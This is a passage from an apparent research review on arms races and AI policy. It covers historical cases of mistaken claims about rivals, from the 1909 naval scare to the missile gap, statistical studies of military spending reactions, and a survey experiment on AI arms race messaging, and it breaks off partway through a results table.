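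Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute points to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the model, whether this objection holds depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely China is to race. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because experts and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. However, the model's results depend on how governments see the danger, and opinion polls are weak evidence of that. Each state would also need a way to check that the other had paused.

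Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious argument for racing in 2024, when he urged the United States to stay well ahead because a large lead would give it time to work on safety and a strong position from which to negotiate rules with China. The models above partly support him, since a leader with a comfortable margin has more room to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that he assumes that China would let the United States pull ahead without starting a war and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. It adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

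Critics also dispute the value of winning an AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned in 2025 whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, losing matters less and a pause becomes easier to sustain.

None of this applies easily to drones, ships or most other weapons. A pause on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest because a catastrophe would hurt the country that caused it as much as its rival. A faulty drone swarm might kill the wrong people or start a war, but it is unlikely to destroy the country that built it. A state that holds back on ordinary weapons while its rival keeps buying them may end up weaker.

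## Historical cases in which the claim was later checked

Governments rarely know at the time whether a claim about a rival is true. Decades later, archives sometimes show what the rival was doing and whether the programs that followed the claim ended when people learned the truth.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that American experts sprinted for the atomic bomb and then for long-range missiles because they wrongly thought they were in a race, and that AI could lead to the same mistake. But they also call China and Russia real threats, and say that not every sprint is mistaken or harmful. Two cases can't show how often false claims lead to harmful programs, and some other cases don't fit their argument well.

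### The naval scare of 1909

In late 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, ahead of its published schedule. It had expected Germany to have 13 of them by the spring of 1912, but now feared 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. Germany had only ten by then, as Seligmann reports in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

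Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. According to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, the government announced four for 1909, with four more if the fears proved justified, and raised the naval budget by £2,823,200. It eventually ordered all eight. The ministers who resisted, led by David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, thought four would be enough, so the scare probably added about four ships.

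The Admiralty's information was mostly right. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building program, admitted that he had promised the contracts for two ships the previous autumn, and said he had wanted a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. Its head of intelligence thought Germany could complete a battleship in as little as two and a half years, or even less with an early start, but German yards needed three years or more. British visitors had seen the excellent shipyards and gun factories, but they knew little about the navy's slow purchasing rules or the armor supplier that kept delivering late.

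The Admiralty seems to have had an innocent explanation from the start. Philip Dumas, who had just finished as naval attaché in Berlin, later said he had reported in August 1908 that German yards were starting early to keep their workers employed during a depression. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, gave the same reason in a letter he wrote ten days after meeting Dumas. Fisher and his colleagues nevertheless came to assume hostile intent, as the spiral model predicts.

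Arms companies supplied some of the evidence. H. H. Mulliner, who managed a gun factory, had warned since 1906 that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding. Arming All Sides says his meeting with ministers had a profound effect on policy, citing the larger budget that the government published ten days later. But Seligmann shows that the Admiralty already knew about Krupp's expansion from its own attachés and distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit. It trusted Trevor Dawson of Vickers, a former naval officer, although his company also stood to profit and later built one of the eight ships.

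Seligmann argues convincingly that the Admiralty's leaders believed what they said about the threat, though some historians suspect they exaggerated it to get money. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge, had opposed naval spending before he took the job, and he risked his career by demanding more ships. In 1913 the Admiralty still described the early contracts as fact in its internal documents. The claim did suit the admirals, who had wanted a larger fleet for years. It also helped persuade the cabinet, which had not wanted one, to order about twice as many ships as the doubters wanted.

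There is less evidence that the scare sped up German building. Germany's 1908 navy law had already set a pace of four large ships a year until 1911, and Germany kept to it. The scare may have affected British-German relations more than the pace of German building. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes mutual suspicion, with Germans fearing an imminent British attack.

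The extra ships also proved useful. Churchill wrote in his memoirs that he and Lloyd George had been right about the German numbers but "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny", since Britain was at war with Germany five years later.

### German air power in the 1930s

British estimates of the German air force were at first too low and later too high. In the early 1930s the Air Ministry expected Germany to build up its air force slowly, and Britain was slow to expand its own. In March 1935 Hitler told British ministers that his air force had already caught up with theirs. This was false, but within months the government adopted a plan for about 1,500 front-line aircraft by 1937, to match the Germans. The false claim clearly affected Britain's program, although Germany was in fact rearming fast.

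By 1937 British planners had gone to the other extreme and thought that German bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. Bombing killed about a tenth as many British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. The German air force was designed mainly to support armies, and in 1938 its own planners doubted that it could do decisive damage to Britain from bases in Germany.

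Fear of bombing helped persuade British leaders to give way to Hitler at Munich in September 1938. An inflated estimate can thus make a government less willing to resist. The contest model similarly predicts that a side will give up if it thinks it is far behind. But Britain kept rearming, and fear was not its leaders' only reason for giving way. Rearmament had started slowly, so few British squadrons had modern fighters at the time.

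People who warn about threats cite the 1930s as often as their critics cite the missile gap. The 1930s are good evidence against waiting for certainty, which would have been disastrous with Germany, but weaker evidence that high estimates are the safe choice.

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942, American scientists were working on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. That month, Hitler decided against a crash program after his advisers told him a bomb would take three or four years. Belfield and Ruhl think better intelligence could have reduced the need for the American project, which cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944. They also point out that the Soviet Union got its own bomb sooner by stealing the project's secrets.

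They concede that the scientists were right to press for the project in 1942, given what the scientists knew then. A decision based on a mistaken estimate can therefore be reasonable, and it is more useful to ask whether officials change course when they learn more. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The American project continued. By then its leaders had other reasons to finish it, including the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project because of the finding about Germany.

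### The bomber gap

At an air show in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which suggested a fleet of up to 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. In March 1956 American intelligence predicted that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a slower heavy bomber with propellers. A 1954 estimate had predicted only about 100 jet heavy bombers by then.

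The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers and kept about 100 Bear bombers in service, so the 1956 forecast was roughly three and a half times too high. The analysts had admitted that they could not predict the size of the bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They had assumed that Soviet leaders would have to rely mainly on bombers to attack the United States, but the leaders chose to concentrate on missiles.

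In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested, largely for B-52 bombers. That July, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s, but it kept the flights secret, so the public argument continued.

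Supporters of air power had wanted more bombers long before the air show. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons, recounts that in 1948 a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Harry Truman thought advisable. The supposed gap gave these supporters a new argument. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had seen the photographs, found it less convincing than Congress did.

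### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missiles. American estimates of the Soviet ICBM force in 1961 fell as that year approached, then dropped sharply when better evidence became available.

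| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Official estimate from the winter of 1959–60 | 140–200 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon adviser, who wrote that the September 1961 estimate of Soviet missile forces found "exactly four ICBMs". The text published in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* gives 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now usually count four launchers at the one operational base, Plesetsk, and perhaps two more at the test range. Ellsberg's number was therefore close to the truth, but the corrected official estimate was still too high.

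An internal CIA history (1975) credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the "information gap" in late 1961. Some analysts had already doubted the high estimates. In April 1960 a working group concluded that the only operational ICBM site was the test range, and its chairman briefed CIA director Allen Dulles. In response, the government set up a permanent group to study the question.

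The effect on American programs is harder to isolate. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the government started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programs in response to the Soviet missile test and Sputnik, both of which were real. Eisenhower had also given ICBM development top priority in 1955, two years before either event. This weakens Belfield and Ruhl's claim that the false missile gap hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The false gap may have increased how many missiles the United States built, but the race to develop them had already begun.

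The decisions about how many Minuteman missiles to build are a better test. Minuteman was a cheap ICBM that the Air Force could keep in underground silos. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By the time his administration prepared its budget in late 1961, it knew the United States was well ahead. It still planned for many hundreds of Minutemen, and the total eventually reached 1,000. Some White House advisers thought far fewer would be enough, while Air Force generals wanted thousands.

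The administration had domestic reasons for a large force, since Congress and the Air Force would have opposed a small one. It was also uncertain about Soviet plans, as Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, explained in a 1967 speech. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and the administration did not know whether it would. He said that with better information about those plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. If he was right, the programs depended more on fear of future Soviet missiles than on the claim that the Soviet Union was already ahead.

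That fear had some basis. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers within a few years. A later estimate, also published by the U.S. State Department, put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, and the total passed 1,000 before the end of the decade. The American build-up may have encouraged this growth, but the 1961 estimate suggests that Moscow wanted a large force anyway. However, the Air Force had predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963, which was more than the estimated total even a year later.

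### The Soviet defense burden

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet military's share of the economy from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The agency had hardly changed its count of Soviet forces. It had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more in rubles than it had believed, which meant that the arms industry was less efficient. This suggested that the Soviet Union was more willing to sacrifice for its military than the agency had thought, but less able to outproduce the United States. Many people instead took the new figure to mean that the Soviet Union had twice as many weapons as the agency had thought.

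Team B, the outside panel that thought the CIA understated the Soviet threat, did not make this revision, although people often confuse the revision with the panel's work. The panel predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235.

In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, compared with 4 to 5 percent a year before that, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, thought weapons spending had grown faster. If the CIA was right, the slowdown began the same year Team B issued its warning. Because weapons spending stayed high, the Soviet Union still added thousands of weapons a year to its large arsenal.

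American military budgets rose by about half after inflation between 1980 and 1985. The warnings helped justify this increase, but so did the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the hostage crisis in Iran and a feeling that the military had declined after Vietnam. These causes are impossible to separate cleanly. The correction does not seem to have had much effect. The budget kept growing for two years after the CIA reported the slowdown, then began to fall as Congress tried to reduce the deficit.

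### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative to develop a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

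The Japanese government spent about $400 million on the project over the decade. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but the project had little commercial success, and in 1992 Japan offered its software to the world for free. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the American response, more than twice as much. The warnings were right that Japan had a plan but greatly overestimated what it would achieve.

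The Japanese project did more to help DARPA win support for the American program than to shape its design. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, wanted to expand computer research for his own reasons, and fear of Japan helped the agency get money from Congress. DARPA also chose military applications that had little to do with Japanese plans. It cut back the program in the late 1980s mainly because the technology fell short and the agency's priorities changed. Although the forecast about Japan was mistaken, some of the money paid for useful research on computer chips and parallel computing.

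### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Some supporters say it drove the Soviet Union into a technology race it could not afford. Podvig tests this claim in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

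At first the Soviet government did little beyond diplomacy and propaganda. Kataev's notes on about 20 meetings of the main defense-industry commission in the third quarter of 1983 list no session on the American plan. A scientific panel concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large programs for missile defense and space weapons. On paper they were comparable in scale to SDI, but most of the projects already existed, and the government did not commit to deploying any of them. The defense industry included the Mir space station and ordinary satellites in the programs, probably to get more reliable funding. Podvig finds no evidence that the response added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy.

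Some of the work did speed up. Skif, a project for a laser weapon in space, dated from 1976, but the 1985 decision moved a test launch from late 1987 to 1986. Engineers planned to launch a mock-up with little working equipment. By early 1987 Soviet leaders were worried about arms talks with the United States and canceled most of the planned experiments. The launch took place that May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit.

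Another project was a direct reaction to American hardware. In November 1984 the Soviet government approved an anti-satellite rocket for a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. The American weapon was not part of SDI, and Soviet industry did not present its version as an answer to SDI.

In 1987 the Soviet government turned to cheaper ways of defeating American defenses, such as decoys, missiles with shorter engine burns, and anti-satellite weapons. It never deployed the planned missile countermeasures, though designers tested a gliding warhead in 1990 and Russia tested it again in 2004. Podvig concludes that SDI encouraged missile development and strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from an arms race.

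Podvig's findings count against the simple story that an American announcement set off a matching Soviet build-up, and against the idea that SDI discouraged Soviet weapons. Soviet scientists judged the technology well, and political leaders eventually limited an industry that wanted to copy it. The evidence comes mainly from one adviser's papers and from interviews, so other archives could change the picture. It is still much better than guessing at Soviet motives from American sources, which the literature had relied on "almost exclusively", according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*.

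### A deception about biological weapons

The United States may also have misled the Soviet Union into an arms program. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a historian and former American diplomat, describes how American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States, to convince Moscow that the program was continuing in secret. Garthoff connects the deception to a Soviet decision to intensify work on biological weapons in January 1973.

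The timing fits, but not closely enough to show that the false reports caused the Soviet expansion. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, puts the main Soviet decision earlier. In a paper for CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, he says the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. If so, only false reports that arrived before then could have influenced the decision. The Soviet program had also begun in the 1920s, and a small group of scientists was pushing to expand it.

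Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who spent about a decade on their history of the program, call the deception "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The summary says only that the deception "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet leaders already held. The Russian archives are closed, and the two historians could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

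The evidence on chemical weapons is weaker still. American agents gave Soviet intelligence false information about nerve gas research to lead Soviet chemists into a dead end. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* quotes a claim that the deception spurred them to develop more lethal weapons, but offers no Soviet documents to support it.

The deception makes it plausible that a false belief about a rival helped a program grow, but the program might have grown just as large without it. In other cases, the rival itself was a source of false information. The 1955 air show, Khrushchev's boasts and Hitler's claim of parity all made a military look stronger than it was and gave its opponents a reason to arm.

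### Do false race claims recur and do damage?

Belfield and Ruhl are right that false claims recur. Governments overestimated German shipbuilding speed, Soviet bombers and Soviet missiles, and each time the error helped people who wanted larger forces. It is harder to show that these errors did damage. The best evidence that a claim changed a program comes from the dreadnoughts of 1909, the British air plan of 1935 and the extra money for B-52s in 1956. Britain later fought the rival in two of those three cases, so the purchases were not entirely wasted.

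These cases are also famous partly because the claims were wrong. Suppose officials issue 100 warnings about rivals and 20 are false. If historians write about 15 of the false warnings but only 5 of the accurate ones, three-quarters of the warnings in the history books will be false. Nobody has a full list of such warnings, so the famous cases can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are wrong.

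Several less famous errors went the other way. In September 1949, when the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb, the CIA still thought it would most likely get one in mid-1953. American intelligence also knew little about the huge Soviet biological weapons program in the 1970s. That decade, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared a whole series of official forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that after the missile gap, American officials usually *underestimated* how many missiles it would build. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, uses Wohlstetter's work to argue that the United States did not drive the nuclear arms race. Wohlstetter avoided picking out famous errors by checking a whole series of forecasts, but his results cover one rival in one period, just after overestimates had embarrassed analysts.

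Belfield and Ruhl recommend better intelligence and a sober assessment of it. The Cold War cases support this, since spy planes and satellites showed that neither gap existed. But the U-2 photographs could not calm the public because they were kept secret, and the United States still built a large Minuteman force after discovering that it was ahead in missiles. In 1909 the British had good information about German contracts but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They needed to know how long German yards took to finish a ship, which they could have worked out from the completion dates of earlier German battleships.

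## Statistical studies of how states react to rivals' spending

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how governments usually respond to a rival's spending, which the famous historical cases can't show. They used yearly military budgets from many countries, including years in which nothing dramatic happened. Their estimates range from almost no response to a large one, and very few of the studies measured what officials believed or said.

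### Estimating a reaction function

A reaction function is a formula for how much one state's military spending changes when a rival's changes. A simple version, based on Richardson's equations, is:

change in own spending = a + b × (rival's spending) + c × (own spending last year)

Researchers look for the values of a, b and c that best fit past budgets. The coefficient b measures the reaction to the rival, and c is normally negative because a large budget is hard to keep expanding. If b is 0.15 and c is −0.25, a lasting one-dollar increase in the rival's yearly spending raises a state's own budget by 15 cents in the first year and eventually by 60 cents (0.15 divided by 0.25).

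An estimate of how a state reacts to a rival's spending is right only if nothing else moved both budgets. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, found that a group of Middle Eastern countries spent about 16 percent more of their national income on their armed forces during the Iraq crises of 1990–91 and 2002–03 than they otherwise would have. Without a correction for those years, neighbors that were all worried about Iraq would seem to be reacting to one another.

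Slow trends cause a similar problem. Gentilucci (2020), in *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China*, reports a correlation of 1.00 between China's military spending and its GDP from 1989 to 2018. Both grew almost without interruption, and any two series that grow this steadily will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Statisticians therefore test for cointegration, meaning that two series keep returning to a stable long-run relationship. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some cointegration between the two countries' budgets, but not in the form that Richardson's model predicts.

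Alliances also make it harder to measure how states react to a rival's spending. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) estimates that when American military spending rises unexpectedly by 1 percent of GDP, 13 NATO allies raise theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP over the next four years. A rival of the United States might be reacting to the whole alliance's spending, but a two-country model would attribute its whole reaction to American spending. Some of the estimated effect on allies may also come from shared shocks, since an event that alarms the United States probably alarms its allies too.

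Errors in the data usually make reactions look weaker than they are. If half of the variation in a rival's recorded spending is random error, the simplest kind of estimate will be only about half the size of the true reaction. Such errors are common. The team behind the Global Military Spending Dataset combined 76 measures and found that sources often disagree about the same country in the same year, according to beSpacific's *How much money has each country spent, each year, on its military?* *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) used the new dataset to repeat an earlier study. The effect of having a democratic ally, which lowers spending, was three times as large as before, and the effect of GDP was five times as large. The paper did not re-estimate reactions to rivals, which might also be larger than older studies suggest.

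Better records of actual spending would still not show what governments believed at the time. A government can only react to its estimate of a rival's budget, but researchers usually have only the figures later entered in a database. If the estimate was wrong, a statistical model may miss a real reaction or show a reaction to spending the government didn't know about.

### India and Pakistan, and the superpowers

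Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed this literature in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, using India and Pakistan as the worked example of Richardson's model. Dunne and colleagues (2009) call India and Pakistan one of the few cases with consistent evidence of an arms race. Results for the United States and the Soviet Union are ambiguous and depend heavily on how researchers set up the model.

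It makes sense that the model fits South Asia better, because India and Pakistan share a disputed border, have fought each other several times and publish budgets in ordinary currencies. The Soviet Union published no usable budget, so researchers had to rely on American estimates. Both superpowers also had many allies and fought wars elsewhere. For example, American spending rose sharply during the Vietnam War, for reasons that a formula containing only Soviet spending leaves out.

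But the evidence is weak even in the best case, India and Pakistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), studies of the two countries' spending disagree on whether there is an arms race. The political scientist Ido Oren noted in 1994 that earlier studies had found every possible combination of positive, negative and insignificant reactions. When he added a measure of hostility between the two countries, he found that hostility raised spending, but that each country spent less when the other spent more. The 2009 paper likewise found that Pakistan spent less when its rivals spent more between 1988 and 2003.

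Dunne and Smith conclude that reactions probably change over time, so an estimate from one decade may not hold in the next. They also warn that researchers have concentrated on races over quantity between similar opponents because those are easiest to estimate. This seriously limits how well the findings apply to military AI, where rivals compete largely over quality.

### How large is the average reaction?

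Many researchers have stopped studying single pairs of countries and instead estimate the average response across many. Collier and Hoeffler (2007), in *Unintended Consequences*, used global data for 1960–99 and found that neighbors' spending was an important influence on military budgets. An earlier version, *Military Expenditure* (2002), averages spending over five-year periods and controls for wars, the risk of rebellion, income, population and democracy. It estimates that when neighbors spend an extra 1 percent of their GDP on their armed forces, a country spends an extra 0.6 percent of its own.

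The increases build on each other because the neighbors react too. In the paper's hypothetical example, Chile spends an extra $100 million on aircraft and Argentina is its only relevant neighbor. Chile eventually spends $157 million more and Argentina $95 million more, so Chile gains an advantage of only $62 million.

The estimate of 0.6 may be too high, because part of it could reflect the country's own influence on its neighbors. If two identical countries react to each other's budgets, and each also changes its budget for reasons unrelated to the other's, a true reaction of 0.34 would produce an estimate of about 0.6. Collier and Hoeffler argue that averaging over all of a country's neighbors reduces this problem. They also acknowledge that governments may copy their neighbors without feeling threatened. Such estimates can depend heavily on the model, as their results for foreign aid show.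 In the 2002 version of their study, they found that aid had no effect on military spending, but in the 2007 version they found that it fueled regional arms races. They found an effect of neighbors' spending in both versions.

Other studies find much smaller reactions, especially to rivals. The table shows what each estimate implies for a country with a $100 billion military budget if the other countries raise their spending by 10 percent and everyone's GDP stays the same.

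| Study | Data | Who spends 10 percent more | Effect on a $100 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and Hoeffler, 2002 | 563 five-year averages, 1960–99 | All neighbors | +$6.4 billion |
| Dunne and colleagues, 2007 | 98 developing countries, 1981–97 | All rivals | +$0.4 billion |
| Dunne and colleagues, 2009 | 103 countries, 1988–2003 | Neighbors and other states that affect its security | +$1.2 billion |
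| Dunne and colleagues, 2009 | 136 countries, 1988–2003 | All rivals | +$0.07 billion, possibly zero |

The first estimate is larger partly because it mostly compares countries with one another. Countries in heavily armed regions tend to spend more, perhaps because the whole region is dangerous. The other three compare each country with itself in different years, so they are a better guide to how much a spending claim would change a country's budget. The neighbor effect in the third row shrinks to about $0.5 billion in the long run once the model accounts for how budgets tend to resemble the previous year's.

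None of these averages describes the United States and China well. In the 2009 paper, reactions to neighbors and rivals were clearest among the 34 poorest countries. Among the 33 richest, the reaction to rivals was practically zero, and spending mainly followed events such as the Cold War and the Iraq crises. In the full sample, eight of 35 countries with rivals tended to spend more when their rivals did, five tended to spend less, and the other 22 showed no reaction distinguishable from chance.

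A government's reaction may also be sensible. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that increases in military spending did not raise the risk of armed conflict in the short run. A 12 percent increase was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict ten years later. This gives some support to the deterrence model, but the reduction came mainly from civil conflicts, and they found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of states. They also measured the effect of spending on conflict, not on rivals' budgets, so their results are compatible with an expensive arms race that never leads to war.

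### Spending or hostility?

The effect of rivals' spending in these studies can come from a rival spending more or from another country becoming a rival. *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2007) tried to separate the two.

Their measure is the logarithm of the total spending of a country's rivals, which is zero for a country with no rivals. If spending is in millions of dollars, their estimate implies that a country that gains its first rival, with a budget of $1 billion, will spend about 31 percent more. If that rival later raises its budget by 10 percent, the country will raise its own spending by only 0.4 percent. Most of the apparent reaction to rivals' budgets could therefore be a reaction to gaining new rivals.

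To test this, they added a variable for each relationship that became hostile or stopped being hostile between 1981 and 1997. One variable, for example, marks the years before Israel and Jordan signed their 1994 peace treaty. With these variables in the model, the effect of rivals' spending became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. Of the 52 changes in hostility, 22 had the expected effect on spending, ten had the opposite effect, and 20 had no clear effect. They call the method "a fairly blunt instrument", and it cannot detect rising tension between countries that were enemies throughout the period, such as India and Pakistan.

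A much larger study, *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett, 2012), also measures danger separately from rivals' budgets. It covers 165 countries from 1950 to 2000 and estimates each country's yearly risk of a deadly clash with another state, using factors such as distance, trade, alliances and type of government. It finds that a country spends about 3 percent more when this risk rises by 1 percentage point.

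These results favor the view that governments respond to real dangers, but they don't rule out that talk of a race also has an effect. Hostility seems to matter at least as much as budgets, and calling another country an enemy may help make it one. However, the studies measured treaties, conflicts and calculated risks, not speeches, so their data wouldn't distinguish a government that talked constantly about a race from one that never mentioned it, if their circumstances were otherwise equal.

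### Studies of estimates and news coverage

In a growing number of studies in the 1980s, researchers doubted that the United States reacted significantly to Soviet military spending, although American officials routinely gave it as their reason for larger budgets. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) modeled the budget process, including public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They found that the United States did react to *estimated* Soviet spending, and that this reaction explained a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978.

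Of these studies, their study comes closest to testing spending claims, because it uses estimates of Soviet spending, which can be wrong. The CIA later said that Soviet spending had slowed, so the United States may have been reacting partly to growth that had not happened. But an estimate differs from a public claim, because officials could have acted on the same figures even if nobody had mentioned them in a speech.

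Sweidan's 2023 study of the United States from 1960 to 2021 came closer to measuring public talk. It used an index of geopolitical risk based on how often newspapers write about wars and international tension. Past military spending helped predict the index, but the index did not help predict spending. This fits the idea that governments decided to spend first and the alarming coverage followed. However, the index covers dangers worldwide, not claims about a particular rival, and it counts reports of real wars as well as talk. The test also shows only which series moves first. If Congress raised the budget because it expected a war, spending would rise before the news coverage without causing it.

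### The United States and China

Recent research on China and the United States mostly compares each country's military spending with its own economy. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026) covers the same years as Gentilucci's paper and finds that Chinese military spending largely follows GDP and American spending only partly does. Neither study estimates how one country's military budget responds to the other's.

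Gentilucci's data show that China spent 2.5 percent of its GDP on its armed forces in 1989 and 1.9 percent in 2018. The military's share of government spending fell from 12 percent in 2001 to 5.5 percent in 2018. These declines count against the idea that American actions pushed Beijing to devote a growing share of its resources to the military. But both shares might have fallen further without American pressure, and Beijing could have responded by moving money from soldiers to missiles without changing total spending.

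The two countries' military shares of GDP had a correlation of 0.6 over the period. Both shares fell after the Cold War, so a common cause, rather than the countries reacting to each other, could explain at least part of the correlation.

In *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, Karaca (2026) used four conditions to judge whether the two countries are in an AI arms race. He found that they met three, including a dispute over the balance of power and a new technology suitable for weapons. They did not meet the fourth, which was a sudden and lasting increase in both countries' military budgets. This agrees with Scharre's conclusion, but total budgets don't show how fast AI spending is growing.

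### A study that could test the claims

To test directly whether claims about a rival's spending affect the claimant's own, researchers would need yearly data on the rival's actual spending, intelligence agencies' private estimates of it, officials' public statements about it, and changes in the claimant's budget. If the claims themselves raise spending, the claimant's budget should grow after a new public claim even when the private estimate has not changed. If officials are only reporting a real threat, the budget should follow the private estimate whether or not anyone discusses it publicly.

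Claims about a rival's spending that changed for reasons unrelated to its forces are hard to find. Exchange rates could help, because a stronger yuan makes Chinese spending look larger in dollars. Researchers could check whether Congress adds more money after years when the yuan rose. A stronger yuan might also affect trade disputes, so researchers should compare programs aimed at China with others, such as counterterrorism.

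Yearly spending totals would give researchers too little data. With only 37 American budgets from 1990 to 2026, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.33 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing hundreds of individual programs would work better. Researchers could record which programs officials had defended by pointing to a rival, then check whether Congress gave those programs more than the president had requested.

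Budget data would also fail to show a race in which states rush new weapons into service without spending more. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) presents data on when every state adopted each of 31 military technologies. Researchers could combine these data with a record of public claims to test whether states adopted a weapon sooner when their leaders had warned that a rival was ahead, and whether those warnings were true.

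## Experiments with the public, officials and simulated governments

With budget data, researchers can rarely separate the effect of a claim about a rival from the effect of the threat it describes. They can in an experiment, because they decide who hears the claim. Suppose a researcher asks 2,000 people whether their country should spend more on weapons, but first tells a randomly chosen half that a rival spends as much as their country does. Both groups face the same rival, and because the selection was random, they should have followed similar news. If 50 percent of those told about the rival's spending want more spending and 44 percent of the others do, the claim probably caused the difference, since chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

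This rules out common causes, reverse causation and a real threat as explanations. But a survey experiment measures what people say a few minutes after reading a claim, so it can test whether the claim changes their minds without showing whether it changes a budget.

### How Americans reacted to talk of an AI arms race

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe ran an early experiment of this kind with 2,000 American adults, published in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses.

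About a quarter of the participants read nothing more. Another quarter read that military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a leaked memo by a National Security Council official. The other two groups read that the two countries might rush to deploy systems they could not control. For one group, this warning ended with Elon Musk saying that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. For the other, it ended with Stephen Hawking warning about autonomous weapons but saying that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

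Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message after the introduction | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
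|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
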